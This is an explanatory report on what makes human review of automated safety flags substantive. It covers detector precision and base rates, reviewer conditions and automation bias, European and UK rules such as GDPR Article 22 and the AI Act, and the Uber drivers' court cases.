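# What makes human review of AI safety flags substantive rather than nominal

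## How safety flags are raised and reviewed

A safety flag is a mark that an automated detector places on a conversation, account, file or action that may be dangerous or against a service's rules. Online platforms run these detectors on posts and images. AI chatbot companies run them on what people type and upload, and on what the model writes back. No staff could read all of this, so the detector picks out a small share, and human reviewers decide or recommend what to do about it. A reviewer's decision can close someone's account, send the police to their home, or leave a real threat unaddressed.

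Human review of a safety flag is substantive when the reviewer has the authority, information, time and motive to change the outcome, and does so when the case calls for it. It is nominal when a person is present but has no real influence on the outcome. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, draws a similar distinction in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It reserves the word "meaningful" for involvement that improves decisions, as opposed to a formality or a symbolic gesture. The two kinds of review can look identical in a company's records, since both leave a reviewer's name and a click on a button.

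### The path of a flag

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists several kinds of detector, including classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists. Hash matching compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of files that people have already verified as illegal, so it finds only known material. A classifier is a statistical model that estimates how likely new material is to belong to a forbidden class. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning about the material before it gives a verdict.

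The kind of detector affects how much a reviewer has to judge. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made 15,079 child-safety reports between January and June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, 12,614 of them came from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier for images not yet in any database. Reviewers have little to decide about a hash match, because someone has examined the same image before, but they have a good deal to decide when the flag rests on a classifier's estimate.

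Most classifiers produce a score, and someone at the company has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged. A lower threshold catches more dangerous items and many more harmless ones. Some flags probably never reach a person. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the typical response to a detected problem on ChatGPT is a warning or a blocked reply, and bans are rare.

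Flags that need human review wait in a queue until a reviewer opens them. The reviewer reads the flagged item and some of its context. At OpenAI, trained staff also look at the rest of the conversation and at behaviour over time. The reviewer then dismisses the flag, warns the user, bans the account or passes the case on. Passing it to someone with more authority or expertise is called an escalation, and an escalation outside the company, such as a report to the police, is called a referral. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists severity, legal requirements and past violations as the factors in choosing a penalty.

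The number of referrals varies greatly by subject. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American non-profit that receives reports of child sexual abuse material, in the first half of 2026. The company disclosed just over 200 referrals to law enforcement for possible violence in the third quarter, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it gave no baseline for comparison.

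The last step is the appeal, in which a user asks the company to look again. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but that is a poor estimate of how often safety reviewers err. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that the bans also cover matters such as opening an account from an unsupported country. Users also filed only about 3.5 appeals for every hundred bans, and some people banned by mistake will have gone elsewhere instead of appealing.

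### How many flags are correct

Suppose a chatbot service handles 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Its detector catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These invented figures give the following result.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,899 | 9,989,101 | 10,000,000 |

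The detector raises about 10,900 flags, and its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 8% (900 flags). Its recall, the share of dangerous conversations it catches, is 90% here. Even though the detector wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless conversations, eleven out of twelve flags are wrong because harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by almost ten thousand to one.

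The general formula uses the recall r, the false-positive rate f (the share of harmless items that the detector flags) and the base rate b (the share of all items that are dangerous).

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a detector catches 90% of dangerous conversations (r = 0.9) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones (f = 0.001). If 0.01% of conversations are dangerous (b = 0.0001), its precision is 8.3%. If ten times as many were dangerous, its precision would be 47%, and on a test set in which half the items were dangerous, it would be 99.9%. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate, and a vendor's test result can be accurate and still mislead reviewers about what share of the flags in their queue are correct.

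Real figures are scarce, but OpenAI published some in November 2026 for a new classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, which makes each flag about twice as likely to be right. The same improvement in the invented example would cut the queue to about 5,700 flags and raise precision to 16%, so about five in six flags would still be wrong.

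Precision can also be much higher than this. At fal, an early partner in the release, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as abuse material that was new to the databases. This figure comes from the reviewers' own verdicts, so it measures precision only if they judged each image for themselves, since a team that confirmed every flag without checking would report 100%.

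Reviewers cannot make up for the detector's imperfect recall, because the 100 dangerous conversations it misses never enter the queue. A detector can also miss more cases for some groups than for others. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, note that OpenAI's classifier caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. They argue that companies need published figures like these to decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in human review.

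### Three ways for review to fail

A reviewer can uphold a false flag. In the example, a reviewer could make this mistake with 9,999 harmless conversations, and one who approved every flag would penalise the users in all of them. The review would then add formal approval without correcting any of the detector's errors.

A reviewer can also dismiss a true flag. This mistake is possible in only 900 conversations, but each of them is dangerous. A reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 92% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether the review works.

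A reviewer may also judge a flag correctly but be unable to act on that judgement. For example, a manager may decline a referral the reviewer recommends, or the software may have already closed the account by the time the reviewer finds the flag mistaken. Training reviewers to judge better would not help in either case.

Even good review leaves many errors at this base rate. If reviewers dismiss 95% of the false flags and uphold 90% of the true ones, they will act on 810 dangerous conversations and about 500 harmless ones, so nearly four in ten of their actions will be mistaken. They will also dismiss the flags on 90 dangerous conversations, in addition to the 100 that the detector missed.

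Wrongly dismissed flags are harder to discover than wrongly upheld ones. A user who loses an account over a false flag knows about it and can appeal. Nobody appeals the dismissal of a true flag, and the company may learn of the mistake only after someone has been harmed. A company that judges its reviewers by successful appeals will therefore overlook the threats they dismissed.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

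*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on philosophy, psychology, law and computer science to propose what a reviewer would need to avoid all three failures. It takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that effective oversight depends on four conditions, each of them necessary and all of them together sufficient. The person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

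One flagged conversation can test each condition. A user describes losing a warehouse job, asks when the night shift ends, and writes that a former supervisor will regret it. Sixty messages earlier, the same user mentioned writing a crime novel.

Causal power means that the reviewer can make a difference to the risk. A reviewer of safety flags must be able to close the account or hand the case to someone who will act, and must also be able to clear the user. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence. An escalation button that sends the conversation to a folder nobody opens is one example. Sterz and colleagues do count an unattractive option as real, so an escalation that takes an hour of paperwork still qualifies.

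Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what each possible action would lead to. A reviewer who sees only the sentence about the supervisor does not have it. The reviewer also needs the earlier messages to judge whether the novel explains everything or is a cover story. Perfect knowledge is not necessary, since a reviewer can be unsure whether the novel exists and still know enough to send the case to a specialist.

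Self-control here means that the reviewer can decide on any of the available courses and carry it through. This takes attention and a clear head. Someone who reaches the warehouse conversation at the end of a long shift may have every message on the screen and take in none of them. The EDPS calls this condition "agency" and connects it with whether operators dare to override a system when they fear the consequences. That addition is worthwhile, but it shifts the meaning. A company would need different remedies for a rested reviewer who fears a reprimand and an exhausted one with a supportive manager.

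Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly, which for Sterz and colleagues includes giving due weight to users' interests as well as to the danger. A reviewer who mainly wants to empty the queue fails this condition, as does one who dislikes people of the user's background. Workplace rules can also affect intentions. If reviewers must write a report only when they depart from the system's output, some will go along with a flag they believe is wrong.

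The authors observe that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. On this account, a reviewer who could not see the conversation or could not change the result was not morally responsible for that result, even if the company named them as the person accountable for the decision.

The scheme is a conceptual analysis, so evidence is still needed to show whether a particular change, such as showing reviewers more of the conversation, leads to better decisions. It also relies heavily on the words "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given setting requires. They define it for the individual overseer, although an employer controls most of what the conditions depend on. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) partly addresses this by adding principles from research on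 job design. It concedes that designers may be unable to stop a person with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating work makes good intentions more likely.

### Automation bias and the problem of checking a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence. The EDPS cites experienced radiologists as one group in which researchers have found it. Sterz and colleagues explain that it is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then reasonable for people to turn their attention elsewhere. If nothing goes wrong for a while, this inattention becomes a habit that psychologists call "learned carelessness". The EDPS concludes that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

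Reviewers may trust safety flags too much or too little, depending on how precise the flags are. At a precision of 72%, a reviewer who upholds every flag is usually right, so all the conditions for automation bias are present. At 8%, most flags turn out to be harmless, and reviewers can easily get into the habit of dismissing them, which puts the 900 true ones at risk. Sterz and colleagues also mention this error, in which people trust a system too little and override correct outputs.

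An older argument suggests that the difficulty lies in the task itself. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), writing about operators in process plants and on flight decks in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. If the computer takes more factors into account and works faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. And if the engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this monitoring task impossible. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, credits her with foreseeing problems that later led to accidents.

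Her argument fits safety flags only in part. Companies install detectors chiefly because a detector can scan 10 million conversations and a team of reviewers cannot. That does not make the detector the better judge of the conversation about the warehouse. OpenAI says it uses human review because automated systems may miss intent and nuance. A reviewer also has a finished text to study, while a plant operator has to follow a process that keeps moving. Her argument applies fully when the detector is a reasoning model that has read the whole conversation and the reviewer has only an excerpt and a few seconds.

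Two of Bainbridge's smaller observations apply more directly to safety flags. Plant managers tried to keep operators attentive by making them keep a log, but she noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers who must type a reason for each decision could likewise do so without thinking about the case. She also asked who notices when the alarm system itself has stopped working properly. The equivalent problem for safety flags is finding the 100 missed conversations among almost 10 million unflagged ones. A reviewer who read 10,000 of the unflagged conversations at random would have about a nine in ten chance of finding none of the missed ones.

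## What European laws and regulators ask of a human reviewer

No European law sets out how people should review safety flags. The closest rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Regulators have therefore had to work out how much a person must do before a decision is no longer solely automated, and most official European guidance on human reviewers began as an answer to that question.

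### Article 22 and the word "solely"

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three conditions for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. There must be a decision about a person, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal effect or affect the person in a "similarly significant" way. Cancelling someone's contract is a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

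A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health data, the company needs explicit consent or grounds of substantial public interest.

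None of this applies if a person takes a meaningful part in the decision. The company then needs no exception, and Article 22 gives the user no right to further human review. Companies therefore have a strong reason to put a person in the process. If mere presence were enough, the cheapest way to avoid these rules would be to have an employee approve every decision without reviewing it.

The EU's data protection authorities tried to rule out token human review in guidelines that they adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes the central passages in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). A company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement", and its oversight has to be more than "just a token gesture". The guidelines call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and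 who considers all the relevant data. The company should also use its data protection impact assessment, the written study of risks that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, to record how far people are involved in the decision and at what stage.

The 2018 test covers causal power and epistemic access, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed. It does not address reviewers who are too tired to think or who only want to empty the queue. A company could technically pass it with well-trained staff who have full authority but only twenty seconds per case.

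The guidelines also treat Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if no user objects. On the rival reading, it is a right that each person has to invoke. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving away from the prohibition in a package of amendments that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an effort to cut businesses' compliance costs. The proposal would also let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

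The change to Article 22 had not passed by late October 2026. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A day later, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council was heading into trilogue, the three-way talks with the Parliament and the Commission that settle the final text.

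### The Dutch guidance

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens consulted on draft guidance on meaningful human intervention in March 2025 and published the final version on 23 July. The summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* lists the same four headings as the draft: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The draft explains each heading through examples and questions a company can ask itself.

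An algorithm may treat a huge sum as a sign of fraud when someone has misplaced a comma, or mark a warehouse employee as underperforming for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. Reviewers can correct such errors only if they are allowed to look beyond the algorithm's data and give weight to what they find. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that without that freedom, the decision could still count as solely automated. A safety reviewer would lack that freedom if they saw one threatening sentence but could not open the earlier messages showing that it was about a crime novel.

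Reviewers also need a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results, how often it is wrong and which groups it flags more often. For safety flags, this means telling reviewers what share of the flags in their queue are correct. If they don't know whether that share is 8% or 72%, they have no sound basis for deciding how much weight to give a flag. Where nobody can master both the subject and the system, the draft suggests a team that combines the two kinds of expertise.

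Under technology and design, the draft describes how a screen can push reviewers towards an answer. A red risk score suggests guilt before they have read anything, and a score of 0.5 means little to someone who does not know how it compares with other scores. Reviewers also tend to hold on to whatever they see first, so a label such as "potential fraudster" at the top of the page can affect how they read the rest. A choice between only "yes" and "no" may rule out the tailored solution that a person would have found before the algorithm was introduced.

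The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests mixing in randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, to keep the work from becoming routine. Reviewers then cannot assume that every case is suspicious. In a safety queue, this would rarely turn up a missed threat, and staff would read the private conversations of people who had not been flagged.

The process heading covers timing, workload, authority and support. The draft sets no minimum time per case because the right amount depends on the decision, but it says review becomes less meaningful as reviewers get less time. It also distinguishes between having formal authority and being able to use it. In one example, a manager sees at once that a monitoring system has linked an alert to the wrong employee, but nobody has shown the manager how to change the record.

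The draft is less clear about mistakes. It says that reviewers should have authority to go against the algorithm without being punished for a mistake, but adds that this does not exempt them from consequences for incorrect decisions. Companies have to decide for themselves where to draw the line. They could reasonably retrain or discipline reviewers who did not read a case, but not those who read it and made a defensible judgement that turned out to be wrong.

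Governance means that the organisation, not the individual reviewer, remains responsible for the outcome. The draft recommends a written policy, training and continued testing. A company can count how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats that figure as a starting point for investigation. The draft also proposes "mystery shopping", in which the company gives reviewers misleading data or outputs to check whether they notice. For safety flags, this would be a seeded test case, which has a known right answer and is placed in the queue unannounced. The draft adds that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm.

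The Dutch regulator presents its draft as a tool, not a checklist. Respondents to the consultation wanted the draft's legal status clarified, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. Such guidance does not bind a court, but a company that ignores it takes a considerable risk, because it comes from the authority that investigates breaches of Article 22 in the Netherlands.

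### The Supervisor's report and checklist

The EDPS is in a weaker position than the Dutch authority because it supervises EU institutions and has no power over chatbot companies. Its 2025 report on human oversight expressly offers no legal interpretation. In May 2026 the EDPS turned the report into a list of practical measures, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, and the EDPS states that it is not designed for formal compliance assessment. The checklist is still the most specific of the European documents, and a safety team could use several of its items with little change.

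On escalation, the checklist calls for documented roles and procedures, and for a formal way to settle disagreements between two reviewers or between a reviewer and a highly confident system. This should include a tie-breaker and, where necessary, a route to senior management. A reviewer who accepts the crime novel explanation would then get a hearing even if the classifier's score were 0.97. But because only disagreement with the system triggers this procedure, a reviewer in a hurry has a reason to agree. A company could reduce this effect by also sending a random share of agreements through the procedure. The checklist item concerns disputes inside an organisation and gives no criteria for referring a case to the police.

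Operators should also have what the EDPS calls "stop-the-line" authority, the power to halt the entire system without risk of reprisal when they suspect a systemic fault. For example, a safety reviewer might notice that a new version of a classifier flags every conversation about a popular crime series. Halting the detector would let real threats through, so the sensible equivalent for a safety team would be the power to suspend automatic penalties while detection continues. The 2025 report also says that operators can use their judgement in individual cases only if they do not fear explicit or implicit consequences for an override.

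The checklist's workload quota is a maximum for each shift, but it has no set number. Operators should have no other tasks while they oversee the system, and those who take high-stakes or distressing decisions should have "cool-down" periods. According to the EDPS report, a single figure would not work because some decisions take longer than others. For example, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a driving offence. Safety flags vary at least as much, from a hash match on a known image to a veiled threat spread over sixty messages.

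Organisations should record and analyse every override, and the job description should state that overriding is allowed. The checklist lists override frequency and the rate of detected errors as possible performance indicators. Logging can discourage overrides, as it did in Polish job centres, especially if only overrides leave a trace. The same document reduces that risk by calling for audits of decision logs in general, which would cover approvals too.

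"Sampling" has two meanings in these documents. In the 2025 report, it means that reviewers check only a sample of the machine's decisions. The EDPS accepts this as practical where volumes are high, but notes that the review comes after the decisions have taken effect and does not protect people outside the sample. In the checklist, it means auditing a share of the decision logs, for example 10%, and the sample should include both positive and negative outcomes.

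That last detail is valuable for safety flags because it brings dismissals into the audit. In the example of 10 million conversations, reviewers who uphold 90% of the true flags and dismiss 95% of the false ones would dismiss about 9,590 flags, 90 of them on dangerous conversations. An audit of a random tenth would cover about 960 dismissals and should find about nine of the dangerous conversations. The same number of unflagged conversations would contain, on average, about 0.01 dangerous ones. Auditing dismissals therefore takes far less reading to find missed threats, though it can find only those that the detector flagged.

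The checklist recommends that more than one person independently review decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights. The 2025 report distinguishes sequential review, in which the second reviewer confirms or challenges the first one's decision, from parallel review, in which neither reviewer knows what the other decided. Parallel review prevents the first judgement from influencing the second.

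How much a second reviewer helps depends on what the company does when the two disagree. Suppose both reviewers have the accuracy just described and make independent errors.

| Rule for acting on a flag | Harmless users penalised | Dangerous conversations dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | about 500 | 90 |
| Both reviewers must uphold it | about 25 | 171 |
| Either reviewer can uphold it | about 975 | 9 |

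A company that adds a second check only before a ban or a referral has in effect chosen the middle row. This protects users well but nearly doubles the number of dangerous conversations that reviewers dismiss. Both effects would be smaller in practice, because two people who read the same text under the same label will often make the same mistake. A safety team worried about missed threats would also need second reviews of some dismissals, which the checklist may not cover because it focuses on high-impact decisions.

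The checklist also includes seeded tests, called "red team" anomaly injections, provided they harm neither the operators' performance nor any individual. The 2025 report models these tests on airport security, where software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and then shows the screener whether they caught them. A safety team would have to attach its test cases to invented accounts so that a reviewer's mistake could not close a real one.

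The EDPS checklist states that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work correctly has a deficient design and should not be used. This standard fits safety flags badly because it would rule out a detector with a precision of 8%, which can be useful if it only selects conversations for a person to read. The standard is reasonable when the same detector closes accounts automatically and people have to reverse its mistakes.

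### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. In most cases, companies may now make significant decisions by machine alone if they give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

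The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, published its interpretation in draft on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should meet five criteria. They should:

- examine the decision early enough for their view to count
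- be able to affect what happens to the person
- be free to change the decision, with the authority to do so
- know enough, through training and qualifications, to understand how the system works, what its outputs mean, and where it can fail or do harm
- weigh the data and other considerations on which the decision rests.

The reviewer has to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions receive no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as involvement in its later decisions. The company should keep a record of what the reviewer did. It also has to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, which reviewers may find hard to explain or challenge.

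One example in the ICO's draft closely resembles a safety flag. An employer's clocking-in system flags a worker who has been late a set number of times, and a manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But this is an easy case because the manager can fully understand a record of late arrivals, whereas a classifier's estimate that a conversation is dangerous is harder to check.

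The rule on timing could affect AI companies more. A person has to be involved before the company applies the decision to the user. If a chatbot company suspends an account the moment a detector flags it and has someone review it the next day, that review cannot make the suspension a human decision. The ICO's draft gives a similar example from banking, in which an automated freeze on an account over suspected fraud can be a significant decision.

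Nominal review therefore has different consequences in the EU and the UK. In the EU, it can mean that an apparently lawful ban is prohibited. In the UK, the company can often make the same decision lawfully without a reviewer, as long as it tells the user and offers review by a person on request. Companies there have less incentive to stage a review before the decision, and the quality of the appeal matters more.

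Two British restrictions would still affect safety work. The first is that a decision based even partly on sensitive data needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in contract or law. Flags about suicide or self-harm will often involve health data. The second concerns "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance, including preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. A company may not use that legal basis for a significant decision made solely by machine. If a chatbot company relied on it to report a user to the police, and the report counted as significant, the decision would need meaningful human involvement.

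The ICO had not published the final British guidance on automated decisions by 13 November 2026, when the contents page of its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described it as forthcoming. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May, and the ICO's *Technology* lists the final text for "Winter 2026". The draft will also inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

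The five criteria omit a point the ICO stressed seven years earlier, that reviewers must be confident nobody will penalise them for an override. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) records this view and the regulator's warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations still implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

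### Three newer EU laws

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates human oversight through product design. Developers of high-risk AI systems must build them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is a modest requirement because a person can know about the bias and still show it. The purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, which is broader than Article 22's concern with the person a decision affects. For systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric features, two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

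These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment to the AI Act that became law in July 2026 postponed them. The amendment grew out of the same reform effort as the GDPR changes, which are still pending. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval. A chatbot company's own threat detector does not clearly belong in either group. The policing category covers systems used by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf, and a company that scans its own service is normally acting for itself.

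The Digital Services Act addresses content moderation directly, but only at the complaint stage. Article 20 requires online platforms to let users complain about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Under Article 20(6), platforms may not decide these complaints solely by automated means, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Users do not need to show that the penalty significantly affected them. But "supervise" is weaker than "decide", and a platform might argue that it complies if staff oversee a largely automated complaints process.

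The same article gives people the right to complain if they reported something and the platform took no action. Some wrongly dismissed cases can therefore be appealed, but only those reported by a person rather than flagged by a detector.

The strongest protection for reviewers is in the Platform Work Directive, which covers companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and delivery services. Article 10 requires these companies to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and to give them the competence, training and authority to override decisions. Employers may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat these staff for doing that job. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The directive protects someone who reviews a fraud flag on a driver, but not someone who reviews threats on a chatbot. Member states had until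 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

### Whether the rules reach a ban or a referral

A blocked reply or a warning on a chatbot is unlikely to be significant enough for Article 22, but an account ban might be. A ban usually ends a contract, which Rijo gives as an example of a legal effect, and it may cut a software developer off from a tool they depend on for income. But a casual user can open an account with a competitor within minutes, and a regulator might regard the loss of a free service as trivial.

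The closest enforcement case only partly supports the wider reading. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts, sometimes on suspicion of fraud. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* emphasises that the drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were closed. Uber has appealed, and even if the fine stands, it will not show how the law treats a user who paid for a chatbot and earned nothing through it.

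In the British draft, the ICO advises companies to apply the safeguards to everyone if they cannot reliably tell whom a decision significantly affects. A chatbot company seldom knows which of its users depend on their accounts for work, so on this advice it would treat all its bans as significant. Some bans might still fall outside the rules, because the ICO does not regard the mechanical application of a simple rule, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, as a decision by the system. A ban for opening an account from an unsupported country seems to fit this description, unlike a ban based on a classifier's score. Hash matches are harder to place, because the software only compares fingerprints but the consequence is an accusation of a serious crime.

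The Digital Services Act may not help the banned user much, because its complaint rules apply to online platforms, which store information and spread it to the public at a user's request. A social network clearly does this, but it is not obvious that a chatbot does if it keeps conversations private. A feature for publishing conversations could change the answer.

Police referrals are even less certain, because the company's report does not itself arrest or charge anyone. A company could therefore argue that the police make the decision that has legal effect. The EU's highest court weakened that kind of argument in its SCHUFA ruling, which held that a credit score can itself be the decision if its recipient draws strongly on it. Whether the police draw strongly on a company's referral will depend on how much they investigate before acting. A referral is easier to fit within the ruling if officers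 go straight to someone's home than if they first spend weeks making inquiries.

Separate rules govern what the police do next. In the EU, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive restricts their solely automated decisions. In Britain, the Data Protection Act's provisions on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) have included a test of "no meaningful human involvement" for police since February 2026. Careful review by the police does not make up for a careless one at the company, because the user's conversation has already left the service. But Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services, including those that are not public platforms, to inform the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It does not prescribe how a person should check the suspicion first.

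Dutch government practice offers a workable model for the steps before a ban or referral. In advice on Article 22, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that organisations may automatically select people for closer examination without a special law, if they have dealt with the risk of discrimination and a person then makes a meaningful assessment. A letter from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) added the condition that being selected must not automatically have other significant consequences. Applied to safety flags, this means a detector may select accounts for human review but may not suspend them while they wait for it. These conditions are hard to meet in practice. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, acknowledged the regulator's concern that its selections did not always lead to meaningful human review, or that it could not yet prove that they did.

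The rules that derive from Article 22 all protect the person the machine has flagged, not anyone that person intends to hurt. A reviewer who dismisses a real threat without reading it breaches none of these rules, because the reviewer has made no adverse decision about the user. A company could comply fully with the GDPR even if its reviewers dismissed every flag this way.

The table sets the main conditions for substantive review against each instrument. A dash means that the provision or guidance contains no specific requirement.

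| Instrument | Power to change the outcome | Information and skill | Time | Protection for reviewers | Second reviewer | Legal force | Reach over chatbot flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Yes | All relevant data; competence | – | – | – | Article binding, guidelines interpretive | Bans arguable; referrals unsettled |
| Dutch guidance (details from the March 2025 draft) | Yes, in practice as well as on paper | Context beyond the algorithm's data; training | Enough for the decision; no figure | No punishment for a mistake, with unclear limits | Team review suggested | Interpretive | Same as Article 22 |
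| EDPS checklist | Yes, including a halt to the system | Reasons, confidence scores, training | Maximum workload per shift | No reprisal for stopping the system | Yes, for high-impact decisions | Voluntary, for EU institutions | None directly |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D, with the draft guidance | Yes, before the decision takes effect | Relevant data; training | – | – | – | Articles binding, guidance in draft | Bans likely where significant; referrals unsettled |
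| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, including a stop function | System's limits; automation bias | – | – | Only for remote biometric identification | Binding from December 2027 at the earliest | Doubtful |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Supervision of complaint decisions | Appropriately qualified staff | – | – | – | Binding | Public platforms; private chatbots doubtful |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Yes | Competence and training | Sufficient staff | No dismissal or discipline for doing the job | – | Binding through national law | None; covers platform workers |

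## Court rulings on whether a person really decided

European law requires meaningful human involvement, but judges must decide what that means when a company and the person it penalised disagree. The most detailed dispute so far concerns Uber drivers whose accounts the company closed for suspected fraud. Much as with a safety flag on a chatbot, software flagged an account, staff reviewed the flag, and the company locked the driver out.

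### The Uber drivers' case

Uber accused some drivers of posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, and others of manipulating the app to spot expensive rides before accepting one, according to van Helden (2021) in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*. The drivers told the Amsterdam District Court that software had made the decision to close their accounts, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber replied that the software only raised a signal, that a specialised team then investigated under internal protocols, and that two of its members had to agree before Uber closed an account.

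This design is careful on paper, and in March 2021 the District Court accepted Uber's description of it and found "meaningful human intervention". The court also refused to make Uber explain its algorithm, because it held that the right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions.

However, the District Court had not tested Uber's description of its review team, because the drivers had not contested it. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that Dutch civil procedure treats a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it. Gellert and his co-authors still thought the case clear-cut, since a whole team had taken the decisions.

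A month later, the same court reached the opposite result in a separate case. On 14 April 2021 it found that Uber's decisions to dismiss the drivers were solely automated, annulled them and gave the company a week to restore the drivers' accounts, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber did not appear in court, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*, so no one described a review team. In both cases the court heard only one account of what the reviewers had done and accepted it.

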